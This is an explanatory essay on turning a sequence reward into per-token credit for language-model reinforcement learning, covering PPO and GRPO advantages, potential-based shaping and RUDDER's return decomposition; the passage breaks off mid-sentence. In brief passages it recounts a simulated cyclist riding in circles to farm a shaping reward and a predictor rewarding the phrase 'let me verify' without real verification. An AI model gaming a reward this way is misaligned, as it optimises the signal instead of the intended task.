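# Return decomposition and the redistribution of a sequence reward to tokens

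## Sequence rewards, policy gradients and the credit a token receives

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making the actions that preceded high scores more likely. Developers of language models use it after ordinary training on text, for instance to make a model follow instructions or solve mathematics problems. The model writes a response to a prompt, and then either a program checks the final answer or a reward model (a second network trained on people's preferences between responses) rates the text. Both methods usually produce one number for the whole response, called the sequence reward.

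The model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, often hundreds in total, and it is unclear from a single score which tokens contributed to it. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. One remedy is reward redistribution, which replaces the final score with a reward at each step, usually so that the rewards add up to the original score. Return decomposition builds such a redistribution by using a network to predict the score from the text and then splitting the prediction among the steps. The split can be wrong, and it may then repeatedly favour the same useless tokens. How harmful that is depends on how the undivided score already affects each token.

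### Text generation as a decision process

The standard description is a Markov decision process, a set of states, actions, transitions and rewards in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies it to text. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt and every token so far, and the action is the next token. The transition is deterministic, since it only appends the token. The policy π(a | s) is the language model, which, given the prefix s, assigns a probability to each possible next token a. Every reward is zero until the response ends, when the reward is the score R. The return, the sum of all rewards in an episode, is therefore R.

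Much earlier work used a coarser description that treats the whole response as a single action. This description loses no information about the score, but individual tokens receive no credit of their own.

In practice, a second term often penalizes the model at each token for drifting from a reference copy of itself. Chan and colleagues point out that this term only restrains the model and carries no information about how to raise the score. The formulas below omit it.

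### The policy gradient

A policy-gradient method estimates the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that the expected return J goes up. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, write the gradient in this general form:

∇J = E[ Σₜ Ψₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the parameter change that makes token aₜ more likely after prefix sₜ. Ψₜ is a number that scales this change, and "the credit of a token" refers to this number in the rest of the discussion. A positive Ψₜ makes the token more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Several choices of Ψₜ give the same gradient on average and differ only in how noisy the estimate is.

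The simplest choice is the total return. A less noisy one is the reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards from step t to the end. Earlier rewards can go because a later action cannot change them, and the proof needs only one short fact. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so

Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0.

The gradient of a token's log-probability averages to zero over the tokens the model could choose, and the average stays zero when the gradient is multiplied by a number fixed before the choice, such as a past reward. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of an online course on reinforcement learning, concludes that past-reward terms have zero mean but nonzero variance, so they only add noise.

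Future rewards do not drop out in the same way. OpenAI's *Extra Material* explains why with a person who chooses each morning between a jog and going to work early, at even odds. An observer who knows only what happened before the choice gives the jog a 50% chance, but learning that the person went to work early lowers that chance to zero. Similarly, a reward that comes after an action can carry information about the action, which the gradient uses.

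When the only reward is a single score R at the end, every token's reward-to-go is R, so using reward-to-go changes nothing. It starts to matter once a method moves part of the score to earlier tokens. The proof that past rewards can be dropped then requires each token's reward to be fixed once that token has been generated. If a method computes the reward from the finished response, later tokens can affect it, so it doesn't count as a past reward in the proof.

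The same fact covers baselines. A baseline b(sₜ) is a number to subtract from the credit, and as long as it depends only on the prefix it adds no bias. The usual baseline is the value function V(s), the expected return from prefix s under the current policy. If Q(s, a) is the expected return after also choosing token a, then the advantage is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

or how much better this token does than the model's average choice at this point. Schulman and colleagues note that this choice of Ψₜ gives almost the lowest possible variance. Nobody knows the true advantage, however, and training algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate it.

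### The PPO and GRPO advantages

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, multiplies each advantage estimate by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and clips the ratio (to between 0.8 and 1.2, say) so that one batch of samples cannot move the policy too far. For the advantage itself it can use generalized advantage estimation, from the 2015 paper. A second network learns V, and the algorithm computes a one-step surprise

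δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

and then a fading sum of these surprises:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ discounts later rewards (for text it is usually 1), and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the sum gives to later terms. When λ = 1 and γ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and Âₜ is R − V(sₜ), the score minus the prediction for the prefix. The learned V then acts only as a baseline, so this version is unbiased however poor V is. When λ = 0, each token before the last gets V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), the change in the predicted score when that token is added. This is much less noisy, but errors in V directly affect the token's credit.

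Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise, because a biased estimate can lead to a poor solution even with unlimited samples, whereas noise increases the number of samples needed. In their simulated walking tasks, an intermediate λ, between 0.9 and 0.99, usually worked best, and they describe the bias at λ = 0 as excessive. The same trade-off applies to language models, but the best λ may differ, because these tasks involved robots that received thousands of small physical rewards.

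PPO therefore gives different tokens different credit, provided that V is any good. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) names two difficulties with this for language models. The value network is typically about as large as the policy, and because usually only the last token gets a score, it is hard to train a V that is accurate at every token. The alternative in that paper, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has no value network at all. The model writes G responses to the same prompt, a scorer gives them rewards r₁ to r_G, and every token t in response i gets

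Âᵢ(t) = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

The right-hand side does not depend on t, so every token in a response gets the same advantage. Take a group of four responses with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. (With n − 1 in the standard deviation they would be ±0.87.) If the first response has 200 tokens, all 200 get +1, including the decisive multiplication and the "Let's see" before it. If only one of the four responses were correct, its tokens would get about +1.73 and the tokens in the other three about −0.58. If all four were correct, every advantage would be zero and the group would contribute nothing to the policy gradient.

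*DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant with process supervision, in which a reward model scores each reasoning step. The algorithm normalizes the step scores over the group and credits each token with the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onwards. This is again reward-to-go, and it distinguishes early tokens from late ones, but it requires a reward model that can judge individual steps.

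### What shared credit does to an irrelevant token

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that every token in a response receives the same credit. They call this a credit assignment failure because, when a response succeeds through one good step, its filler is reinforced as much as that step. This is true of any single response, but not on average across responses.

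Suppose a response opens with "So" or "Well", each half the time, and the choice has no effect on whether the answer is right. In the group with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, the two openings can be assigned to the four responses in 16 equally likely ways. In 6 of them, "So" appears equally often among the right and wrong answers, and its probability doesn't change. In 5, "So" appears more often among the right answers and gains probability, and in the other 5 it appears more often among the wrong answers and loses exactly as much. Most groups therefore change the probability of an irrelevant token, sometimes by a lot, but the average change is zero.

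The general reason is the fact about probabilities again. Leave aside the division by the standard deviation, and the shared credit is an estimate of R − V(s₀), where s₀ is the prompt. Averaged over everything that may follow token aₜ, this equals

A(sₜ, aₜ) + [V(sₜ) − V(s₀)].

The bracketed term depends only on the prefix and acts like a baseline, so it adds noise but no bias. The remaining term is the true advantage, which is zero for a token that makes no difference to the expected reward. In practice, GRPO departs slightly from this because it uses clipping and divides each response's loss by its length. Because of the division, a token that changes only the response's length can still have its probability raised or lowered.

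Mishra and colleagues also argue that in tasks with many turns and many rewards, GRPO acquires a bias that grows with each turn, because it subtracts an estimate of the starting state's value from the whole return. The term they derive consists of past rewards and the difference V(sₜ) − V(s₀). It is an error in the advantage estimate, but it would be more accurate to call it growing noise, because it is fixed before the action is chosen and so drops out of the expected gradient, as the bracket does.

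They trained a four-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with groups of 2, 4 and 8 responses, and found that the gradient contributions of a group stayed close to two effective directions whatever the group size. Uniform credit may be part of the cause, but the experiment is at most suggestive because it varied only the group size and not the way of giving credit.

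A finer scheme has to improve on shared credit. Shared credit is noisy, and the noise may be severe in a long response, but more samples reduce it. If a finer scheme lowers the noise but consistently pushes certain useless tokens in one direction, more samples will not remove that bias.

### Potential-based reward shaping

One well-known method adds intermediate rewards without changing the best behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm that showed why such a method is needed. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize riding away from it. The cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

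Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of extra reward that rules this out. Choose a potential Φ, any function of the state alone, and on each move from state s to state s′ add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The optimal policies are then the same as before. A cyclist who rides a full circle returns to the starting potential, so without discounting, the added rewards over the lap sum to zero. The proof shows that the new Q(s, a) is the old one minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, the ranking of the actions and their advantages do not change.

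With γ = 1 the extra rewards over a response of T tokens telescope:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The model's output affects Φ(s_T), the potential of the finished response, but not Φ(s₀), which depends only on the prompt. The theorem therefore requires Φ to be zero at the end when γ = 1. The equivalent for tasks of fixed length, given in the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, is to subtract the last potential from the final reward.

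For text, this end condition is the main requirement. The state contains the whole prefix, so if a token's extra reward depends only on the prefix up to and including that token, the running total of these rewards is a function of the state and can serve as Φ. Any such scheme therefore has the right form, but it meets the end condition only if it subtracts the accumulated total at the end. A bonus of 0.01 per token, for example, is a potential difference with Φ equal to 0.01 times the length so far. Without the final subtraction, it rewards longer responses. If Φ is also zero at every prompt, each response keeps its original total, and the old and new rewards are return-equivalent, meaning that every policy has the same expected return under both.

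Suppose a three-token response has a final score of 1, and Φ is 0.5 at the prompt, 0.2 after the first token, 0.9 after the second and 0 at the end. The shaped rewards are −0.3, +0.7 and +0.1. Under full reward-to-go, each token's credit is the sum of its own shaped reward and all later ones, which gives 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. These credits equal the original score minus Φ at the prefix before each token, so shaping amounts to subtracting a baseline. Even a large error in the 0.9 would not change the second token's credit, which is 1 − 0.2, because the 0.9 cancels in the sum.

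It does suffer if the algorithm looks only one step ahead and uses the 0.7. PPO lies between these two cases. Schulman and colleagues show that shaping with Φ = V and then discounting the shaped rewards by λ gives PPO's advantage estimate. So the theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the best, but not that updates using an estimate with λ below 1 move the policy towards it.

### Credit as a reward and credit as a weight

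Methods that split a sequence reward use the result in two ways. Some treat each token's share as a reward. Chan and colleagues, for example, multiply the final score by each token's share of the reward model's attention and add the product to that token's reward. They defend this by citing the shaping theorem. The training algorithm then sums rewards as usual, so a token's credit includes the shares of all the tokens after it. Other methods leave the rewards unchanged, compute one advantage for the whole response as GRPO does, and multiply that advantage by a separate weight for each token.

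The same attribution can lead to very different updates. Suppose a four-token response has a score of 1 and an advantage of +1, and a method attributes 70% of the score to the third token and 10% to each of the others. Multiplying these shares by four gives weights that average one.

| Token | Share of the score | Credit if the share is a reward (reward-to-go, no baseline) | Credit if the share is a weight |
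|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the shares are used as rewards, token 3's large share also counts toward the credit of tokens 1 and 2, which end up with more credit than token 3 until a baseline corrects for it. This is partly reasonable, because the earlier tokens may have made the good one possible. If the shares are used as weights, token 3's share affects only token 3, which is weighted seven times as heavily as its neighbours. In a failed response with advantage −1, the same weights would penalize token 3 seven times as heavily as its neighbours.

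The shaping theorem applies only to the first route, because it concerns the best policy under changed rewards, and a weight does not change the rewards. A weight changes the gradient estimate directly. If it depends on which token the model chose, the argument that an irrelevant token's contribution to the gradient averages to zero no longer works as it stands.

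## RUDDER: turning a delayed return into stepwise rewards

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced return decomposition for tasks in which a reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. The researchers tested their algorithm, also called RUDDER (short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards"), on simulated worlds and Atari video games. They did not use a language model, but the theory also applies to text, where it is simpler because each prefix contains all the earlier tokens.

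### Why delayed rewards slow learning down

To choose between actions, an algorithm needs Q(s, a), the expected immediate reward plus the expected future reward. When the only reward comes at the end, almost all of Q is future reward, and both standard ways of estimating that part work poorly.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning moves the estimate for the current step towards the reward just received plus the current estimate for the next step. If only the last step earns a reward, its effect spreads back one step per episode and is shrunk by the learning rate α each time. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that if all estimates start at zero, the estimate for an action i steps before the end first changes in episode i, by α^(i+1) times the reward. With α = 0.1, an action five steps before the end first receives a millionth of the reward. Its estimate remains biased towards the starting value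 until further updates add more of the reward. Eligibility traces carry the reward back several steps within one episode, but shrink it by a factor λ at each step. With λ = 0.9 and a delay of 200 steps, less than a billionth of the reward reaches the action.

"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" concludes from this that the number of updates TD needs grows exponentially with the delay. But the theorem covers only the size of the first update, and later episodes add to it, so the number of episodes needed is partly an empirical question.

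Monte Carlo learning averages the complete returns that followed an action. This average is unbiased but noisy, because each return also depends on chance events after the action. The RUDDER paper shows that randomness at one late state adds variance to the estimates of all earlier states that can lead to it. The number of affected states grows exponentially with the delay at first, then linearly once nearly every reachable state is affected. The effect is milder for text, because the exponential growth requires many different histories to lead to the same state, and a prefix has only one history. Randomness at a late token therefore affects only the estimates for the prefixes that lead to it. Each estimate is still noisy, because the response's score depends on everything the model writes after that prefix.

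RUDDER changes the rewards so that the expected future reward is always zero. Q then equals the expected immediate reward, which an algorithm can estimate by averaging. The paper gives the example of a watch repairer who must decide whether repairing a certain brand is profitable. The sales price is known, but the repair costs come now and the delivery costs later. If the repairer knows the average delivery cost and adds it to the repair cost straight away, no future cost remains to be estimated, and the repairer can decide by averaging over past repairs of that brand. *Blog post to RUDDER*, by the Linz group (ml-jku), describes the same idea as a ledger of expected reward. Whenever the expectation changes, the change is immediately given as a reward, and the ledger returns to zero.

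### Return equivalence and the optimal redistribution

RUDDER's definitions start from a sequence-Markov decision process (SDP), in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, as in a Markov decision process, but the reward may also depend on earlier steps. Two SDPs that differ only in their rewards are strictly return-equivalent if they have the same expected return for every episode, not just for every policy. RUDDER defines a reward redistribution as one that preserves each episode's return or its expected value, so it always produces a strictly return-equivalent process.

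By Theorem 1, the original and redistributed processes have the same optimal policies. This is because an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and each policy has the same expected return in both processes.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues overstate what follows from this when they conclude that even a poor redistribution ensures correct learning. Suppose a scheme assigns the whole score of every response to the first token. The totals are unchanged, so Theorem 1 applies, but an algorithm that uses reward-to-go would give all later tokens zero credit and learn nothing about them. The appendix defines a causality condition that excludes this case by requiring the expected reward at a step to depend only on what has happened up to that step. But the theorem does not require this condition, and return equivalence alone does not show whether the reward went to the right steps.

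The quantity that does measure this is κ, the expected sum of all later redistributed rewards given the current state and action. A redistribution is optimal when κ is zero at every step before the last. By Theorem 2, for a task with a single reward at the end and for a given policy, this is equivalent to

E[rₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, sₜ, aₜ] = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),

where rₜ is the redistributed reward for action aₜ and Q belongs to the original task. So each step earns, on average, the change in the expected final return. The first step has no predecessor and earns Q(s₀, a₀) itself.

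If each reward equals the change in Q-value, the expected sum of later rewards is zero from any point onwards. This is because the original task gives no reward before the end, so the Q-value at one step is the average of the Q-values that can follow it, and the expected change is zero. Conversely, if later rewards average zero, the rewards given so far must add up to the current Q-value, so each one must equal the latest change in it. When the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the Q-value is the probability of success, and an action that raises it from 0.5 to 0.8 receives a reward of 0.3.

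Theorem 3 describes what a learning algorithm gains from this. Under an optimal redistribution the new Q-value is the expected immediate reward, and it equals the old one minus a term that depends only on the state:

Q_new(s, a) = E[r | s, a] = Q(s, a) − ψ(s).

Here ψ(s) is the average Q-value of the previous step, given that the agent is now in s. It is the same for every action in s, so it acts as a baseline and leaves the advantage function unchanged from the original task. A policy-gradient method can therefore use the immediate redistributed reward as an action's credit and ignore all later rewards.

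In general, an optimal redistribution needs the looser SDP, because the reward depends on the previous step as well as the present one. In text the present prefix already contains the previous step. Appending a token has only one possible result, so Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) is simply V(sₜ), the value of the present prefix. The optimal reward becomes

Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ) = A(sₜ, aₜ),

which is the true advantage of the token (the first token also gets V(s₀), a constant for the prompt). A token that makes no difference to the expected score gets exactly zero in every response, whereas under shared credit it gets zero only on average over many.

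PPO would assign the same credit at λ = 0 if its value network were perfect. So for text, the theory gives a familiar target, and the practical question is how accurately one can estimate it.

### From a prediction to stepwise rewards

The Q-values are unknown, so RUDDER replaces them with predictions from a function g, which takes the sequence of states and actions and predicts the return of the whole episode. RUDDER uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM) for g. An LSTM is a recurrent network that processes a sequence one element at a time and stores information in memory cells. RUDDER trains it by ordinary regression on finished episodes. The LSTM makes a prediction at every step, and errors near the end count for more in training because less of the outcome is still random by then. The reward for a step is the change in the prediction, hₜ = g(up to t) − g(up to t − 1).

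The authors call this turning reinforcement learning into pattern recognition. In the blog post's example, an agent must pick up a key and open a door to reach a treasure. Its chance of getting the treasure rises when it takes the key, stays level while it walks, and rises again at the door. A network that predicts the treasure from the whole episode can reduce its error most by recognizing these two events, and its prediction then jumps at exactly the steps that deserve the reward. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) lists several successors that do without this split and train stepwise rewards directly to add up to the return.

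The predictions will not add up to the true return, because g makes errors and the reward may be random. RUDDER therefore adds a compensation after the last step, equal to the true return minus the sum of the rewards already given. This keeps the total correct, so Theorem 1 applies. If g is perfect, the compensation averages zero and the redistribution is optimal. The RUDDER paper acknowledges that early in training, one cannot tell from the compensation whether g was wrong or the reward was random.

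Suppose a three-token response is wrong, with a true return of 0. The predictor estimates the return as 0.5 after the first token, 0.9 after the second and 0.2 after the third.

| Step | Predicted return | Redistributed reward | Reward-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.9 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Token 3 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Compensation | | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The rewards and the compensation add up to 0, as they should. If the predictions are right, the mistake is at token 3, and token 2 gets credit even though the response failed. The RUDDER paper presents this as a strength and suggests giving RUDDER episodes played by human experts, since it would reward good moves even in an episode that ended badly and give negative reward to the moves that spoiled the outcome. GRPO would give all three tokens the same negative advantage.

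Now suppose the 0.9 is an error and the true expectation after token 2 is still 0.5. Token 2 then receives 0.4 too much, and token 3 loses 0.7 when it should lose 0.3. These errors do not cancel in their effect on the policy, even though they sum to zero. Any token the model chose in third place would have received 0.4 too little, so that penalty works like a baseline and on average does not change the policy. But the bonus depends on the choice of token 2, and another token in its place might not have received it. If the predictor makes the same mistake whenever that token appears, the policy will learn to produce it more often. More samples do not remove this misplaced credit.

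The compensation does not help an algorithm that uses only immediate rewards, because it arrives after the last token and is not counted in token 2's credit. Reward-to-go does include it in that credit. For text, the redistributed rewards are the same as those from potential-based shaping with g as the potential. The 0.9 therefore cancels out of token 2's credit in the last column, as it did in the shaping example, and serves only as the baseline for token 3.

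In some experiments, RUDDER spreads the compensation evenly over the steps instead. The three rewards would then be about 0.43, 0.33 and −0.77. This avoids one large correction at the end, but each reward depends on the final outcome, so it is no longer fixed when the model chooses the token.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues offer three ways to estimate Q-values from the redistributed rewards. The simplest assumes the redistribution is optimal and averages the immediate rewards. The most careful learns an estimate of κ and adds its step-to-step change to the rewards. If a reward of ρ is predictable ten steps before RUDDER assigns it, this correction adds ρ at the earlier step and subtracts it at the later one. The third uses eligibility traces, which add later rewards with fading weights, much as PPO does. RUDDER also has to keep adapting its predictor because the Q-values depend on the policy,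 which changes during training. Arjona-Medina and colleagues say that standard theory can establish that the joint learning process converges under the usual assumptions, but that convergence to an optimal policy is difficult to prove because the process can settle at a suboptimal stable point.

### Prediction differences and other attributions

Differences between predictions are one way to split g. RUDDER also considers integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient of the output along a path from a neutral input to the real one, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs layer by layer. Both are forms of what the paper calls contribution analysis, which measures how much an input contributed to the prediction. The paper contrasts this with sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the prediction would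 change after a small change to the input. Sensitivity analysis can miss an action that contributes a great deal to the predicted return, because a slight change to that action may make no difference to the prediction.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer prediction differences for two reasons. First, integrated gradients and relevance propagation use the whole finished sequence, so the reward for a step depends on what came later. The same action after the same history can therefore get different rewards in different episodes, which they describe as a random reward with high variance. Second, subtracting consecutive predictions partly cancels their errors. The two predictions share the same past and nearly the same estimate of the future, so if both are 0.2 too high, their difference is still correct.

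Rewards that depend on later tokens can bias policy gradients as well as add noise, and the bias may be the more serious problem. It can arise when an algorithm leaves past rewards out of a token's update, because that token may have affected those rewards. Prediction differences avoid this problem as long as g takes only the prefix as input.

### Explaining away

An accurate predictor can also give credit to the wrong steps. If the only reward comes at the end and the process is Markov, the last state must contain everything that determines the reward. In a game, this might be a score on the screen or a key in the inventory. A network can then predict the return from the last state alone and give no credit to the action that obtained the key. RUDDER calls this "explaining away" because the late state already accounts for the reward.

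RUDDER addresses this by giving the network differences Δ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, sₜ, aₜ) between consecutive state-action pairs instead of the states. The key then appears in the input only at the step when the agent picks it up, so the network has to remember that event to predict the return. This choice fits Theorem 2, in which the optimal reward is also a function of two consecutive pairs. The argument also depends on the assumption that the differences are statistically independent, so that no later difference contains information about an earlier one.

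That assumption is hard to satisfy. In the Atari experiments, the input combined the pixel difference between two frames with the current frame, which can still show a score or an inventory. For text, the newest token is the obvious difference input, but tokens are far from independent. A solution may contain its decisive step in the second line and repeat the result in the last. A predictor that recognizes only the repeated result will change its prediction only at the last line. Its predictions for complete responses would still be excellent, so testing accuracy on finished text would not reveal the problem.

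### Experiments

The first experiments use three small tasks, each designed to expose a weakness of a competing method. In all three, the algorithms store Q-values in a table, and the main measure is how many episodes they need to reach 90% of the best possible return.

Grid World is a test for TD learning. An agent on a 31 × 31 grid starts d squares from a bomb, and the episode ends after about 1.5d steps. If the agent has visited the bomb, it receives a reward of 1,000 at the end with probability one half. Each step towards the bomb gives a small negative reward and each step away gives a small positive one, so running away looks attractive at first. For delays from 2 to about 14 steps, RUDDER learned faster than Q-learning with eligibility traces, Monte Carlo learning and Monte Carlo tree search, with p-values below 10⁻¹². According to the appendix, however, RUDDER used the optimal redistribution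 from the theory in this task. The result therefore seems to show how fast learning becomes once the rewards are in the right place, more than whether an LSTM can put them there.

The Choice tests this and is a hard case for Monte Carlo learning. Only the first action matters. It sends the agent into one of two groups of states, one of which carries a bonus. After that, the agent moves at random between "charged" and "neutral" states, and each visit to a charged state adds to or subtracts from the final reward. These amounts cancel on average, but they can hide the bonus in any one episode. The LSTM can learn what a charged state is worth and assign that part of the return to the visits, which leaves a much less noisy signal for the first action. The average number of episodes over 100 trials was as follows.

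| Delay | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning with traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 30 | 3,667 | 41,922 | 305,894 |

RUDDER's learning time hardly depends on the delay, and the p-values are below 10⁻⁸. This is the most convincing of the three results because RUDDER had to learn the redistribution itself. The paper also claims that RUDDER's lead over Q-learning grows exponentially with the delay, but the numbers don't support this. Q-learning needed 466,531 episodes at a delay of 40. Successive ten-step increases in the delay multiplied its learning time by 2.6, 1.8 and 1.5, whereas exponential growth would keep the factor constant.

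Trace-Back is a task for comparing RUDDER with reward shaping. The agent makes 20 moves on a 15 × 15 grid, but only the first two affect the reward. Going up and then right gives −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while anything else gives 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER was again faster than every other method, including three kinds of shaping with three potentials each, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁷. The paper attributes this to shaping adding rewards without removing the delayed one, so TD still has to propagate it back to the early moves.

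Chance is unlikely to explain such small p-values, but these are tiny environments built to be difficult for the other methods. The Atari experiments were a broader test, comparing PPO trained on RUDDER's redistributed rewards with PPO trained on the original rewards in 52 games. Both used the same hyperparameters, tuned for the baseline, and each trained for 200 million frames with three random seeds. RUDDER learned faster on average in 32 games and the baseline in 20. At the end of training, RUDDER had the higher score in 29 games and the baseline in 23.

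This is weak evidence of a general benefit. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 32 to 20 would occur about one time in eight, and one at least as uneven as 29 to 23 about half the time. The case for RUDDER rests more on four games that the authors picked because a high score in them depends on delayed rewards.

| Game | RUDDER | PPO baseline | Delay in frames | Delayed event |
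|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 192 | 56 | 200 | striking pins |
| Solaris | 1,827 | 616 | 122 | navigating the map |
| Venture | 1,350 | 820 | 150 | finding treasure |
| Seaquest | 4,770 | 1,616 | 272 | collecting divers |

In three of the four games, the score roughly tripled. The exact ratios are not very reliable, because each game had only three seeds and the authors selected the games, but the pattern fits the theory, which predicts the largest gains when delays are long. The paper warns that RUDDER may not be effective when rewards are not delayed, since training the LSTM takes extra time.

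A language model's score comes at the end of a response, often hundreds of tokens after the decisive one, so it resembles these four games more than the other 48. The game scores do not measure how often the redistributed reward went to the right frames. The paper illustrates the redistribution with a single episode of Bowling, in which the reward moves from the end of the game to the moments when the player steers the ball and when the pins fall. This result is plausible, but the paper's main text does not measure the accuracy of the redistribution across games.

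### Spurious rewards

Arjona-Medina and colleagues list among RUDDER's limitations that redistribution "may introduce disturbing spurious reward signals". Such signals come from prediction errors. If the true expected return does not change at some step, the reward there should be zero, but a predictor whose output fluctuates between 0.50 and 0.53 will produce small rewards and penalties.

This is why RUDDER uses an LSTM rather than a feedforward network, which makes a fresh prediction from each state-action pair. After the agent in the treasure example has taken the key, a feedforward network must recognize the key in every new image and predict the same return each time. The walk to the door can take thousands of steps, and each prediction error produces a spurious reward. An LSTM can store the event once, after which its prediction stays constant and produces no reward unless something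 else changes its memory.

The RUDDER paper also argues that an LSTM's predictions tend to be more accurate, because it can reuse what it has stored, and that its errors are more likely to cancel. Consecutive predictions rely on the same memory, so their errors are usually similar and mostly disappear when one prediction is subtracted from the next. These arguments are reasonable but untested in the main experiments, which do not compare the two kinds of network.

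The cancellation removes errors that persist from one step to the next, such as predictions that are too high throughout a response, but not errors that begin at a particular token. This limit matters more for text than for games. If a predictor has learned that responses containing "let me verify" tend to be right, its prediction will jump at that phrase even in a response where the model verifies nothing, and the jump becomes a reward. The LSTM's default of no change protects against random fluctuations, which more samples would average out anyway. It offers little protection against a misleading cue that the predictor has learned from its training data and applies every time, because an LSTM can store such a cue as easily as a useful one.

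## Successors of RUDDER: regression, alignment and uniform spreading

RUDDER predicts the return and turns changes in the prediction into rewards. Several later methods learn the stepwise rewards directly and require only that they add up to each episode's return. This is simpler, but many sets of rewards have the same total, so each method needs a further criterion for choosing among them.

### Fitting stepwise rewards to the return

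Least-squares return decomposition trains a network r̂(s, a) that assigns a reward to each state-action pair. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, write its loss as

L = E[ (R − Σₜ r̂(sₜ, aₜ))² ],

where the average runs over stored episodes. Suppose an episode has a return of 1 and the network predicts rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The sum is 0.4 too low, and this error pushes all three predictions up equally. Only other episodes that contain some of these steps without the rest can separate them. An early version, *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), used a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to decompose the return.

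Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, analyse the simplest case, in which the numbers of states and actions are small and the return really is a sum of stepwise rewards. If d counts how often each state-action pair occurs in an episode and r lists the unknown rewards, the return is a noisy measurement of d · r. Linear regression can then estimate r from many episodes:

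r̂ = (DᵀD + λI)⁻¹ Dᵀy.

The rows of D are the count vectors, y holds the returns, and λ is a small penalty on large rewards. Efroni and colleagues combine this estimate with deliberate exploration and prove that the total shortfall against the best policy grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. But their bounds also grow with the number of states, and in text every prefix is a separate state, so the bounds are too loose to be useful.

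### Two actions that always occur together

Suppose every successful episode so far contains action A followed by action B and has a return of 1, while every failed episode contains A′ followed by B′ and has a return of 0. For the successful episodes, the regression requires only that r̂(A) + r̂(B) = 1.

| r̂(A) | r̂(B) | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
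| 2 | −1 | 1 |

If only A matters, the top row is correct, and the split 0 and 1 gives all the credit to the useless action. But all four rows have zero error, and no number of additional episodes of the same kind would change that.

The agent can resolve the ambiguity by trying A′ with B. That episode fails, so r̂(A′) + r̂(B) = 0. A is therefore worth 1 more than A′, and B is worth the same as B′. A constant can still be moved from one step to the other, but this does not affect any choice. The optimistic algorithm in the Efroni paper looks for such episodes by adding a bonus to policies that combine steps in ways the past data has not covered.

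This remedy does not work for text. B after A and B after A′ have different prefixes, so they are different state-action pairs with separate rewards. Even if the model has tried every combination, any amount of reward can be moved from A to whichever token follows it without changing any response's total. Two sets of token rewards that have the same total for every response differ exactly by a potential-based shaping term whose potential is zero at the start and the end. The regression loss is therefore the same for a split that gives each token its true advantage (plus a constant for the prompt) and one that gives the whole score to the last token. The network's design and training procedure determine which split it learns.

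Like any shaping term, this freedom is harmless under full reward-to-go, but it matters for algorithms that look one step ahead and for any method that uses the fitted rewards as token weights.

### Randomized return decomposition

Ren and colleagues started from a practical problem. Their episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and the loss requires running the network on every step to learn from a single return. Randomized return decomposition (RRD) instead samples K of the T steps and scales up the sum of their predicted rewards:

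L_K = E[ (R − (T/K) Σ_{t in sample} r̂(sₜ, aₜ))² ].

The scaled sum is correct on average but varies with the sample, and squaring the error turns this variation into a penalty. Ren and colleagues prove that

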